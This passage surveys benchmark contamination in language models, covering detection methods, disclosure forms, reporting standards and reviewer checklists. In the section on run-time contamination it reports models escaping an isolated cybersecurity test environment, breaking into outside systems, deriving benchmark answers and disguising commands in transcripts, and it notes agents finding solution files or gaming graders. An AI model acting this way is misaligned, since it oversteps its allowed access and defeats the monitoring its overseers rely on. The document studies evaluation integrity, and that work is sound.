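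In a later, less encouraging audit, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) tested CoDeC and two other methods on 25 models, and only 201 of 335 results were correct. In one experiment, CoDeC flagged every training split, but also every test split, which the models had not seen. Another method wrongly flagged two benchmarks as training data for OLMo 2, probably because the benchmarks' training and test splits differ in style or difficulty.

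The two studies are compatible, since it is easier to tell unrelated datasets apart than two splits of the same dataset. But a registry's maintainers need to know which split a model was exposed to, because exposure to test answers has different consequences from exposure to training examples. Zawalski and colleagues say that a high score does not prove that a dataset was in the training corpus, as similar data can have the same effect. Such results justify recording a suspicion and asking the developer about it.

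### ConStat: measuring inflation

ConStat leaves aside what the model saw and asks whether its score is higher than its performance elsewhere would predict. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, define contamination as inflated performance that does not carry over to a similar benchmark. The test has five steps:

1. Choose a reference benchmark that tests the same ability, and a set of reference models. The researchers used 20 models.
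2. Run the suspect model and the reference models on both benchmarks.
3. Fit a curve through the reference models' results. For any score on the reference benchmark, it gives the score to expect on the original. This corrects for one benchmark being harder than the other.
4. Subtract the suspect model's expected score from its actual score. The difference is the effect size, written δ.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with randomly redrawn models and test items, a procedure called bootstrapping. The spread of the results gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the model were not contaminated.

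In symbols, δ = S(original) − H(S(reference)), where S is the suspect model's score and H is the fitted curve.

The researchers illustrate this with two models that both score 72% on the original benchmark. The first scores 60% on the reference benchmark, and from that score the curve predicts 37% on the original. Its effect size is therefore 35 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.01%. The second model's effect size is 4 points, with a p-value of 30%, so its result could easily be chance.

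The meaning of δ depends on the reference benchmark. If the reference consists of the original questions reworded, a large δ suggests that the model memorised the wording. If it consists of new questions of the same kind, δ also includes gains from contamination that carry over to reworded questions. δ is hardest to interpret when the reference is a different benchmark for the same ability. For example, Microsoft's Phi-2 had a δ of 36 points on GSM8K when the reference was MathQA, another mathematics test. Dekoninck and colleagues suspect that the difference in format was responsible, since models can write out their reasoning on GSM8K but must choose an answer immediately on MathQA.

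The ConStat paper tests its method on models deliberately contaminated by fine-tuning on benchmark questions or rewordings of them. With new questions as the reference, ConStat detected contamination in 98% of the 61 models. Its estimates of the effects were also close to the true values, which were known because half of each benchmark was held back. The one model it missed on GSM8K had a true effect of about 5 points. Contamination from a stray web page may often be weaker than this deliberate training, so the detection rate in practice could be lower.

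One study found that Mistral-7B's score of 39% on GSM8K was about 8 points higher than expected from the performance of reference models. This is evidence of inflation, but it doesn't prove that the model saw the test, because a developer can also inflate a score by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark. Contamination that all the models share will not show up in this comparison.

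Reworded questions are a weak reference for detecting contamination, as a controlled experiment shows. For *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 new programming tasks whose answers could not be worked out from the question. For each of two models and two programming languages, one copy learned the answers to half the tasks and a second copy learned the other half, so every task had a score with exposure and one without. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 3.2 to 10.3 points on reworded versions, so comparing the two would have missed nearly all of the inflation.

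### How many flags would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate test can lead to many false accusations if most of the cases tested are clean. Suppose a registry tests 1,000 pairs of models and benchmarks, of which 100 are contaminated. The test detects 70% of the contaminated pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated | 70 | 30 | 100 |
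| Clean | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

Of the 115 flags, 45 are wrong, or about 39%, because the test wrongly flags 5% of the 900 clean pairs. If 500 of the 1,000 pairs were contaminated, the same test would give 350 correct flags and 25 wrong ones, so about 7% of its flags would be wrong. With only 10 contaminated pairs, nearly nine flags in ten would be wrong. Nobody knows what proportion of pairs is contaminated for current models, so a registry cannot work out how reliable its flags are from the test's error rates alone.

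Requiring a second test would help if the two tests' errors were independent. With the same error rates, about 49 contaminated pairs and two clean ones would fail both tests. Only about 4% of the flags would then be wrong, but half the contaminated pairs would go unflagged. If an unusual style can cause a false positive on both tests, however, they will tend to flag the same clean pairs, so it is safer to combine different kinds of evidence, such as recitation and a ConStat result.

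The same problem affects p-values. Someone who tests 20 clean models at the usual 5% threshold can expect one false alarm. Dekoninck and colleagues adjusted their results for the number of tests they ran. A registry that relies on volunteers cannot make this adjustment unless contributors also report the tests that found nothing, and a contributor with a competing model has little reason to report those tests.

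### Why finding nothing does not clear a closed model

In the example above, 30 of the 885 unflagged pairs are contaminated. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of contamination from 10% to 3.4%, which is useful but not conclusive. Many real tests are much weaker. If a test detected 10% of contaminated pairs and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, a negative result would lower the probability only from 10% to 9.5%.

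Closed models are the hardest to clear of contamination because outsiders cannot search their training data and often cannot see the probabilities they assign to text. Outsiders can ask a model to recite test items, but Balloccu and colleagues point out that a failure to recite them proves little. Later training can also hide traces of earlier contamination, so Anand advises treating a negative result as weak evidence. When the training data is public, a search can rule out exact copies of test items but not paraphrases.

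### Grading the entries

Since the methods support different conclusions, a single label of "contaminated" is too coarse. A registry could use four grades:

| Grade | Evidence required | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure shown | Test material in data known to have trained the model, an admission by the developer, or long and distinctive recitation | The model saw the material; its effect on the score is unknown |
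| Exposure suspected | A membership-inference result, or partial or predictable recitation | The case needs further investigation |
| Inflation measured | An effect size with its uncertainty, from ConStat or a controlled comparison | The score is too high relative to the stated reference; the cause may be unknown |
| Tested and clean | A named test that found nothing, with its error rates | That test found no evidence; other contamination remains possible |

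A registry needs separate fields for exposure and score inflation, because one can be established without the other. ChatGPT's recitation of CoNLL-2003 shows exposure to the training split but doesn't measure inflation. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, inflation was measured without proof of exposure.

An editor must also judge whether contamination of a model affects a paper's conclusion. Suspicion is enough to justify asking the authors for a reply or a new test. If the paper claims that the model did a task without labelled examples, proof that it saw some undermines that claim, whatever the effect on its score. If the paper claims that one model beats another, the editor also needs to know whether contamination inflated the score by more than the gap between them.

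*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, lists what an audit should record: the material in question, the access the investigators had, the data they used to calibrate the test, an analysis of false positives, and the time between the benchmark's release and the end of the model's training data. A registry should also record the model's version and the benchmark's split.

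## What authors and developers are asked to disclose

The people who train or test a model know details that a registry's maintainers can only infer, such as which files it was trained on and whether it had web access during the test. A disclosure form gives them a set structure for reporting their contamination checks and the results. Two forms from 2023 cover leakage in scientific studies, where the researchers have usually trained the model themselves. Later proposals cover benchmark scores, which are often reported by people who did not train the model and cannot see its training data.

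### Model info sheets and REFORMS

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, designed the "model info sheet" for studies that use a model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. By answering 21 questions, the researcher has to argue that the model does not suffer from any of eight types of leakage. The types fall into three groups:

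- The training and test data are not cleanly separated. There may be no test set at all, or the same records may appear in both sets. The researcher may also have used the whole dataset to fill in missing values or to choose the model's input variables.
- The model uses an input that it should not have. One study predicted whether patients had hypertension from data that included whether they took drugs for it.
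- The test data do not represent the cases that the claim is about. For example, a study may claim to predict gene mutations in new patients but test the model on patients who also appear in the training data.

In their study of civil war prediction, they needed the code and data to find the leakage that had given complex models their apparent advantage over logistic regression, because it was not visible in any of the papers. Most of the reviews in their wider survey of leakage had examined only the text of papers, so they treat the survey's count of affected papers as a lower bound.

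Kapoor and Narayanan argue that a model info sheet would have exposed the leakage in each of the civil war papers. This assumes that the papers' authors would have described their steps accurately, including mistakes they did not recognise. A researcher who filled in missing values before splitting the data might not think to mention it, but is less likely to omit it if asked directly.

*REFORMS* (2023) is a broader checklist for machine-learning studies in any discipline, with 32 items in 8 modules and a guide to answering them. In the leakage module, authors show that they prepared the data and built the model using only the training set, describe how they handled duplicates and related records, and explain why each input is legitimate.

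These questions suit an author who controls the training data. An author who tests a closed language model can describe the prompts and the scoring, but cannot know whether the developer trained the model on the test items. A form for benchmark scores therefore needs an option for stating that nobody outside the company knows the answer.

### The 2026 disclosure form

In August 2026, Angulo and colleagues published a form with four fields, to accompany each reported score:

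1. *Strata*: scores for subgroups of the test, such as rare diseases, with the number of items and the uncertainty for each.
2. *Elicitation budget*: the software that ran the test (the harness) and its version, the resources the model could use, the number of attempts, and how the evaluator combined them.
3. *Contamination controls*: a status for each of five types of contamination.
4. *Regeneration*: whether the benchmark's makers have published a procedure for generating new items.

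The first two fields are there because even an uncontaminated score means little if the reader doesn't know which cases it covers or how hard the evaluator tried to get a good result. An evaluator can fill them by citing another published record that has this information.

The five types differ in how information about the answer reaches the model. In *direct* contamination, the training data include the test items, whether word for word, paraphrased or translated. In *derivative* contamination, the training data include the documents used to write the items. A private test built from published medical case reports has this problem from the start. *Temporal* contamination occurs when a model has to predict an event or a discovery and its training data already include the outcome.

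In *distributional* contamination, the test items are new but follow a familiar pattern, so the model can answer them without the reasoning that the test is meant to measure. Angulo and colleagues call run-time contamination *acquired* contamination. Keeping a test private prevents only the direct type.

For each type, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". The record below is adapted from one of the form's worked examples, for an AI agent tested on clinical genomics.

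| Field | Entry | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strata | Reported | Four published patient groups, each with its size and a margin of uncertainty |
| Elicitation budget | Reported | Fixed version of the harness, one attempt, randomness setting at zero, retrieval disabled |
| Direct | Controlled | The scored items are not published with their answers, and the files carry a marker that helps developers filter them out |
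| Derivative | Not controlled | The items come from case reports that search engines index |
| Temporal | Unknown | Developers state when their training data end, but outsiders cannot verify the date |
| Distributional | Not controlled | The benchmark deliberately compares scores with those on a harder variant |
| Acquired | Unknown | The network was off and the evaluator reviewed the transcripts, but nobody monitored the boundary of the test environment |
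| Regeneration | Items only | The makers have not published a way to generate new ones |

The original example lists acquired contamination as "controlled". The software that checks completed forms issues a warning about this entry. Under the form's rules, it should be "unknown", because no independent evidence shows that the model stayed inside its test environment. The example shows how easily an evaluator who has taken sensible precautions can claim too much.

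Evaluators can enter "unknown", because an honest evaluator of a closed model would otherwise have to leave the field blank or guess. They should say why they entered it. The information may be unverifiable, they may not have checked, or someone may know the answer and be keeping it confidential. The reason shows readers who could resolve the doubt. Evaluators can check for acquired contamination in their own transcripts, and for distributional contamination by changing names and numbers in the items, so "unknown" for either usually means that they didn't check. For the other three types, they often need information that only the developer has.

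### Why run-time contamination needs a separate entry for each run

The first four types depend on the model's training data, so an assessment of a given model and benchmark stays valid when someone repeats the test. Run-time contamination depends on the circumstances of each run, such as whether the model has web access and may be able to find the answers instead of working them out.

*Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025), from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that CAISI staff had been running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not specify a clear preferred setting, and the staff noticed the difference only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. Anyone comparing the scores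 would have assumed that the conditions were the same.

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating models on a cybersecurity benchmark, with some safeguards switched off, when the models escaped their deliberately isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face. Angulo and colleagues draw on a later investigation by staff of the evaluation organisation METR and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generated the answer to each task, which was possible from its published code without a break-in. The investigators did not establish whether this affected any reported score.

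The investigators also estimated that more than 7% of the transcripts they examined contained commands that the agents had deliberately disguised. A transcript is therefore weak evidence that a model stayed within its limits, so the form has a separate entry for monitoring from outside the test environment. One incident does not show how often this happens, and Angulo and colleagues do not claim that it does.

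### What the audit found

Angulo and colleagues also measured how much of this information existing documents contain. They assembled 41 documents and kept 38: 12 system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), 19 benchmark papers and 7 reports by third-party evaluators. Two coders who had not helped design the form looked at the first capability score in each document. For each variable, they recorded whether the document reported it fully, partly or not at all. One of the researchers then settled their disagreements.

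| Variable | Reported fully | Reported at least partly | Agreement between coders (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strata | 39% | 58% | 0.18 |
| Elicitation budget | 13% | 92% | 0.10 |
| Direct | 5% | 21% | 0.33 |
| Derivative | 0% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Temporal | 8% | 16% | 0.31 |
| Distributional | 8% | 11% | 0.00 |
| Acquired | 5% | 38% | 0.24 |
| Regeneration | 11% | 50% | 0.35 |

Only 5% of the documents fully addressed direct contamination, and none addressed all five types. The figure for acquired contamination comes from a single third-party report among the 21 documents where the model could access outside information. Because the coders examined one score per document, a system card that described contamination checks for another benchmark received no credit for them. The audit therefore measures how well documents support a typical score and may miss a developer's best work.

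The last column gives Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two coders would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The version used here gives partial credit when the coders choose neighbouring grades. Averaged over the eight variables, observed agreement was 0.759 and chance agreement was 0.693, which gives a kappa of only about 0.21. When one coder graded some documents a second time, the two sets of grades had a kappa of 0.84.

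The zeros for derivative and distributional contamination are less alarming than they look, because nearly every grade was "not at all", which made chance agreement very high. The coders gave the same grade in 79% of cases for each. This shows that they can agree when information is missing, but they had too few disclosures to judge for us to know whether they would agree on the quality of one.

The form's question about acquired contamination would be harder to enforce. The coders gave the same grade in only 55% of cases. Ten of the 18 disagreements that remained after a clarification were about whether the question applied to the evaluation. The share of documents with full reporting could be from 0% to 45%, depending on how the disputes are resolved. If a journal rejected papers for inadequate disclosure on this point, the outcome could depend on who read them.

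A conference or journal could still require authors to complete every field, and software can check that they have. On a second measure of agreement, which is less sensitive to rare answers, the variables for direct contamination, elicitation budget and regeneration passed the threshold of 0.6 the researchers had set in advance, but those for strata and acquired contamination did not. Angulo and colleagues have since replaced the disputed guidance on acquired contamination with a step-by-step rule, but nobody has tested it. Nobody has tested whether authors can complete the form reliably either, though completing it should be easier than extracting the same facts from somebody else's report.

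### STREAM and Evaluation Cards

Other reporting standards cover more of the evaluation but give less attention to contamination. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out criteria for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Readers give a report one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. The criteria include how the evaluators prompted the model, which tools it had and how many times they ran the test. According to Angulo and colleagues, none concerns contamination. A report could therefore receive full marks without stating whether the model had been trained on the questions.

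Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard, which did not yet exist when the reports came out. They did not publish a measure of agreement between readers, so it is unclear whether STREAM's three grades are easier to apply consistently than those in the later audit.

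Both of these approaches depend on someone writing or grading a report. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a system that collects information already published in leaderboards, papers and evaluation logs. The system covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results, and shows readers what information is missing without grading or penalizing the gaps. The researchers chose this design because people have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

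Their data show that evaluators publish little about even basic settings. At least one detail needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation the system checks for. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results for the same model and benchmark, the outside evaluator supplied 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developer supplied none.

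The Evaluation Cards framework includes contamination among the items that evaluators should settle before they run a test. Angulo and colleagues object that a statement made at that stage cannot establish what the model did during the run. The cards also rely on published information, so they cannot recover a check that nobody reported, whatever the type of contamination. One field relies on developers to volunteer whether a model or benchmark is still maintained, and it was empty throughout the collection at the time of the study.

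### Asking developers to report overlap

Developers are best placed to report direct contamination. In *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*, Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024) argue that any developer who publishes a score on a public benchmark should also report how much of the benchmark's test data appears in the training data, or release the training data so that others can check. They compare this to expecting statisticians to publish confidence intervals with their estimates. Under their proposal, the developer would choose the benchmarks and the method of measuring overlap.

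Zhang and colleagues examined the leading models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024, and found that nine developers met this standard. Four had released their training data, and five (OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer) had published an analysis. Three of the nine qualified only after the researchers contacted them. Of the other 21, Google had published too little about its method, and 20 had published no analysis.

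The standard was low, since the researchers did not judge the quality of developers' methods. Even an accurate overlap figure can include stock phrases. When they searched the Pile, a large open training corpus, they found a match for "Which one of the following could be a complete and accurate list of the", which is common in LSAT questions. They use the neutral term "train-test overlap" partly because not all overlap is harmful.

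In a later, narrower audit by Angulo and colleagues, none of the 12 system cards mentioned direct contamination in connection with the score that the coders examined. Zhang and colleagues gave credit for an analysis in any of a developer's documents, so the difference between the counts does not show that reporting has got worse since 2024. The audit suggests, however, that a reader who looks up a score in a system card is unlikely to find the overlap figure beside it.

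Zhang and colleagues had first tried to establish a common protocol in which every developer would use the same benchmarks and software. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers did not adopt it, which the researchers attributed to a lack of incentives. Letting each developer choose a method made the request easier to accept, but readers cannot compare the resulting figures between models.

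### What official guidance requires

Governments have so far mostly treated contamination as a risk for evaluators to manage, and have said less about what to publish with a score. CAISI's guidance comes closest to a reporting rule for run-time contamination. It distinguishes "solution contamination", where a model gains access to information that improperly reveals the answer, from "grader gaming", where a model exploits a fault in the scoring. CAISI encourages evaluators to share their transcripts or, if they cannot, the test settings and the method they used to look for cheating.

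NIST released a broader draft, AI 800-2, in January 2026. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as preliminary, voluntary guidance, with one of its three sections on analysing and reporting results. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft warns that internet access can introduce contamination and advises evaluators to qualify their claims.

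In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published more specific advice. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to consider the risk of contamination when they choose a benchmark, to check transcripts for models that searched for answers online or found solution files, and to document any problems they find. If a model's output during a test includes a statement that it is being tested, evaluators should report this alongside the results. *Best Practice* does not tell evaluators to publish a contamination status with every score.

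The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to meet some of their obligations under the EU's AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its chapter on safety and security. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, meaning broadly that the result is sound for the conditions of the test. A contaminated score would be hard to defend as internally valid, but a general requirement of validity does not oblige developers to publish overlap figures.

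The code's transparency chapter includes a form on which developers describe the data they used to train, test and validate a model. However, they need to state only the categories of their training data sources, according to *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). A reader could not tell from an entry such as "web crawl" whether the crawl contained a particular benchmark.

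### The problem of self-reporting

All of these forms rely on people to report weaknesses in their own results, and readers can seldom check the answers. A developer may write "controlled" after a careless search or no search at all, and even a sincere statement can be wrong. Zhang and colleagues recall that OpenAI reported no contamination in GPT-4's results on problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site. Horace He's comparison of older and recent problems then cast doubt on that statement.

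Angulo and colleagues accept that outsiders cannot verify the disclosures, but argue that the form makes "an absent claim conspicuous, not a false one impossible". At present, when a paper does not mention contamination, readers cannot tell whether the authors found none, could not check or never considered it. A completed form would distinguish these cases, and a false entry would be a specific statement that someone could later challenge. Angulo and colleagues also warn that readers may take a completed form as evidence of good practice, and that listing five types of contamination gives an author five places to write "controlled" without support.

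The value of this reply depends on the evidence submitted with the form. Run-time contamination is the easiest type to check, because the evaluator holds the transcripts and can publish them. The SWE-bench maintainers had already published transcripts when users discovered that agents could find solutions in a project's version history, so outsiders could assess the effect on the leaderboard. For direct contamination of a closed model, outsiders can compare the developer's statement with recitation or probability tests, but those tests are too unreliable to settle a dispute.

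In July 2026, NIST launched a programme that tests models on data their developers cannot see, so the tests do not depend on a developer's word (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). The programme starts with models that process both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. By Angulo and colleagues' classification, keeping the data private deals with direct contamination. But if NIST's genomics questions come from published research, a model may still have been trained on the papers that contain the answers.

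## What peer reviewers are asked to check, and whether checklists work

Peer reviewers are often the first outsiders who can question an author's account of contamination, and the last who can do so before the paper appears in conference proceedings. In 2023, Sainz and colleagues asked the field to address contamination during peer review, but in 2026 the author checklists at two of the main venues still had no question about it. Reviewers can raise it under more general headings, but no rule requires them to. Trials in medicine and animal research suggest that adding a question would change little unless someone checked the answers.

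### ACL Rolling Review

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the leading NLP conferences, including EMNLP and NAACL. Papers for these conferences go mainly through a shared reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review (ARR). Authors complete a "Responsible NLP" checklist of 23 questions about limitations, data, experiments, human annotators and the use of AI assistants. For most questions, authors must cite the relevant section of the paper if they answer "yes" and give a reason if they answer "no".

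No question in the version online in May 2026 mentions contamination. The closest ones ask for the size of the training, development and test splits, how the authors chose a model's settings, and whether a result comes from one run or the best of several. The guidance also advises against tuning settings on the test data. These questions cover mistakes authors can make with data they control. A researcher who tested ChatGPT on CoNLL-2003 could answer all of them honestly, and the reader would still not learn that the model could recite part of the dataset.

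ACL Rolling Review's reviewer guidelines mention contamination in a list of common criticisms that are often unfair. Item H14 is the complaint that authors should have compared their system with a closed model. According to the guidelines, such a comparison "may not be meaningful" because of test contamination and the general lack of information about closed models. This protects authors who left out a closed model. There is no matching advice about papers whose main result comes from a closed model, although the same doubt applies to them.

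A reviewer who wants to question such a paper can use other items in the guidelines:

- M4 requires authors to give a reason for their choice of models and benchmarks, linked to what they claim.
- R2 covers claims that go beyond what the evidence supports.
- G2 covers methods that authors justify by citing an earlier paper, when the earlier method was itself unsound.

It is harder for a reviewer to ask for a new contamination test. Under item H13, a missing experiment counts as a weakness only if the paper's claim depends on it, and the reviewer has to explain why. If a review ignores this rule, authors can report it to the area chair, who oversees the paper's reviews. The reviewer therefore needs specific evidence about the model and benchmark, which a contamination registry could provide.

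### NeurIPS

The 16-item checklist for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2026) does not mention contamination or leakage. In one item, the conference asks for the data splits. In another, on reproducibility, it accepts that access to a closed model may be limited but expects other researchers to have some way of reproducing or verifying the results. Reproducibility does not help with contamination, because a contaminated model will usually produce the same inflated score when someone else repeats the test.

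On the NeurIPS checklist, "N/A" can mean either "not applicable" or "not available". If NeurIPS added a question about contamination, an author who had trained a model from scratch on new data and an author who didn't know what a closed model was trained on could both answer "N/A". The disclosure form by Angulo and colleagues distinguishes these two cases. However, NeurIPS requires a one- or two-sentence justification with every answer, so a careful author could explain there which meaning applies.

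NeurIPS comes closer to addressing contamination in its separate track for evaluations and datasets. The track's call for papers invites studies of benchmark "saturation or overfitting" (NeurIPS, 2026). A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. Overfitting here roughly means that models have become good at a particular test without a matching gain in the ability it measures. In the track's reviewing guidelines, NeurIPS (2026) asks reviewers to assess whether benchmark papers deal adequately with both problems.

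Contamination can contribute to either problem, but a benchmark can be contaminated long before scores approach the maximum. A reviewer might reasonably read the instruction as including or excluding contamination. The mandatory checks for benchmark papers cover anonymity, code and, for new datasets, access and documentation, so they don't resolve the ambiguity.

The track may make later contamination more likely by requiring datasets from accepted papers to be public by the deadline for the final version. Other researchers can then inspect a benchmark for errors, but web crawlers can also collect its questions and answers. NeurIPS allows restricted access in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons, and does not name contamination as one of them.

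### Sanctions for misusing a checklist

ARR's reviewers can flag a paper for inappropriate checklist answers. Since December 2024, egregious cases may lead to desk rejection, which is rejection without a full review. The examples in the guidelines are answering "yes" to everything, including questions that do not apply, and leaving out required justifications. Reviewers can excuse minor honest mistakes, such as a wrong section number.

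Publishing completed checklists also puts pressure on authors. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that the completed checklist would appear with each accepted paper at EMNLP 2025 and later ACL conferences. NeurIPS also publishes the checklist with the final paper and desk-rejects papers that arrive without one. At both venues, a "no" with a proper justification is generally not a reason to reject a paper.

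These sanctions all concern how authors fill in the form. As long as the form has no question about contamination, authors can leave it unmentioned without breaking a checklist rule. If a venue added such a question, publishing the answers might matter more than threatening rejection, because readers could compare the answers with evidence that emerges later.

### Questions a reviewer could ask

The proposals and methods in earlier sections suggest a list of questions. A reviewer can answer some from the paper and others from its code and records, but only the model's developer can answer the rest.

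| Source of the answer | Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Which version and split of the benchmark produced the score? | A model may have seen one split and not another |
| Paper | Does the conclusion assume that the model had seen no labelled examples? | Exposure to the training split is then enough to undermine it |
| Paper | Did the model's training data end before the benchmark came out? | If so, the initial training is unlikely to have included the finished test |
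| Paper | Which contamination tests did the authors run, including any that found nothing? | A single positive result among many tests may be a false alarm |
| Code and records | Could the model reach the web or any solution files during the test? | It may have found the answers instead of working them out |
| Code and records | Do the transcripts show it looking for answers? | This can reveal run-time contamination that the settings did not prevent |
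| Code and records | Do any test items appear in data that the authors used for training? | This is ordinary leakage, which the authors can fix |
| Code and records | Does the model do as well on new questions of the same kind? | A large drop suggests that the original score was inflated |
| Developer | How much of the test split was in the training data, and how was the overlap measured? | Outsiders cannot search a secret corpus |
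| Developer | Did the training data include the documents behind the benchmark, or synthetic text based on it? | A search for exact copies of the questions would miss both |
| Developer | Did the company train on test items that researchers had typed into its products? | Researchers know what they sent, but not how the company used it |

The questions about splits and zero-shot claims are based on the position paper by Sainz and colleagues, and the questions about dates and unsuccessful tests are based on *EvalSafetyGap* and ConStat. CAISI's guidance covers access to answers during a test. Kapoor and Narayanan cover the authors' own training data, and ConStat covers new questions. The questions for developers come from Zhang, Angulo, Balloccu and their colleagues. Only the question about the version and split has a direct counterpart in the ARR and NeurIPS checklists.

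Reviewers will answer mostly from the paper. ARR does not require them to run code, inspect datasets or read appendices. Even the question about new test items may need the authors to run another experiment.

*CodeIE*, an ACL 2023 paper, tested GPT-3 and Codex on CoNLL-2003. A reviewer asking such questions could have seen from the paper that it relied on closed models and an old public benchmark, and that it made a claim about learning from a few examples. Only OpenAI could have confirmed what the models were trained on, but the reviewer could still have asked the authors to state this uncertainty and to add a dataset released after the models' training ended. Under today's ARR rules, that request would be justified because the paper's claim depended on what the models had been trained on.

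Authors are better placed than reviewers to contact a developer, because reviewers must keep submissions confidential. Doing so is sometimes worth the effort, as Zhang and colleagues found when they contacted developers about overlap. If the developer does not reply, the authors can say so, and the reviewer can ask them to narrow their conclusion.

### How NLP authors fill in checklists

ACL conferences have used checklists since 2020, so there is evidence on how authors respond to them. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. On the checklist used then, authors stated whether their paper included details such as the number of parameters, the data splits and a link to the code.

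The researchers could compare the answers for ten of the items with an earlier study of what 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 reported. Eight of the ten appeared more often after the checklist was introduced. The comparison probably exaggerates the improvement, because the later figures come from authors describing their own papers, while the earlier ones come from people who read the papers to check. Reporting practices may also have been changing for other reasons. The rates hardly changed across the four conferences, which span about a year.

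In an earlier study of NeurIPS 2019, authors stated that their code was available for 38.8% of submissions, but the figure fell to 27.7% when at least one reviewer had to confirm it. If the same proportion of claims was wrong in the ACL data, the share of submissions with a link to code would fall from the reported 45.9% to about 33%. Reviewers can easily verify a link to code, but would find it far harder to check a statement that a model had not been trained on a benchmark.

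Magnusson and colleagues also found that papers with more "yes" answers had a higher acceptance rate. This does not show that the checklist improved the papers, since careful researchers may both report more and do better work. Papers with "yes" for every item were accepted less often than the trend would predict. The researchers suspect that some people who answered this way had ticked every box without reading the questions. At the two conferences that asked reviewers about the checklist, 17.0% found it very useful, 59.9% somewhat useful and 23.2% not useful.

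They recommended publishing the responses to increase accountability. EMNLP 2025 did so, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) collected the published checklists of 3,214 accepted papers. Authors knew readers would see their answers, and the desk-rejection rule was already in force.

Many of the forms were still filled in carelessly. In the conference's main track, 281 of 1,809 checklists (15.5%) contained at least one contradiction, such as saying that the authors had used no data, code or models but had documented them. The paper's abstract puts the share at 6%, but the detailed results support the higher figure. In Findings, a second track for accepted papers, the share was 18.1%.

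Jinnath and Zhao also examined 2,074 "no" answers that needed a justification and classed 44.9% of the justifications as inadequate. This figure is less reliable because they classed anything up to ten words as too brief, without judging the content. A valid reason such as "we could not find the dataset's licence" would therefore count as inadequate. The clearer failures are the 213 answers, about 10%, that had no justification. A single empty box is probably not the egregious misuse that ARR's rule is meant to punish, so the threat of desk rejection may have had little effect on such lapses.

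The study provides less evidence about the "yes" answers, because Jinnath and Zhao recorded which sections authors cited but did not systematically check whether those sections answered the question. They did come across papers that cited their limitations section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical details. A busy author could likewise answer a contamination question by citing a sentence that mentions the problem but reports no check.

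### Randomised trials

Unlike studies of existing checklists, randomised trials can separate the effect of a checklist from other changes in a field, and journals in biology and medicine have run such trials. The IICARus trial, reported in *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019), tested a checklist based on the ARRIVE guidelines, which set out what a report of an animal experiment should include.

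The journal *PLOS ONE* randomly assigned 1,689 manuscripts submitted between March and June 2015 to two groups. For one group, staff asked authors for a completed ARRIVE checklist giving the page where each item appeared. The other group went through the usual process. Authors, editors and reviewers did not know about the trial. The journal accepted 672 papers, 340 in the control group and 332 in the checklist group. (The abstract gives the total as 762, which does not match the group figures.) Two trained assessors, who did not know which group a paper belonged to, scored each accepted paper on 38 items.

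No paper in either group met all the guidelines. The median paper satisfied 36.8% of the relevant items in the control group and 39.5% in the checklist group. Only one item improved by more than chance could easily explain. The share of papers describing how the animals were kept, including their food, lighting and temperature, rose from 52.1% to 74.1%. The checklist also added about three days to the median time a paper spent in the editorial office.

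Authors in the checklist group submitted a completed form with all but 31 of their 332 accepted papers, but nobody at the journal compared the forms with the papers. Hair and colleagues conclude that making a checklist "mandatory" without such a comparison has little or no effect. They contrast their result with research on ten *Nature* journals, where reporting improved relative to other journals after a checklist became compulsory at the first revision. That research did not assign papers at random, so other differences between the journals may have contributed.

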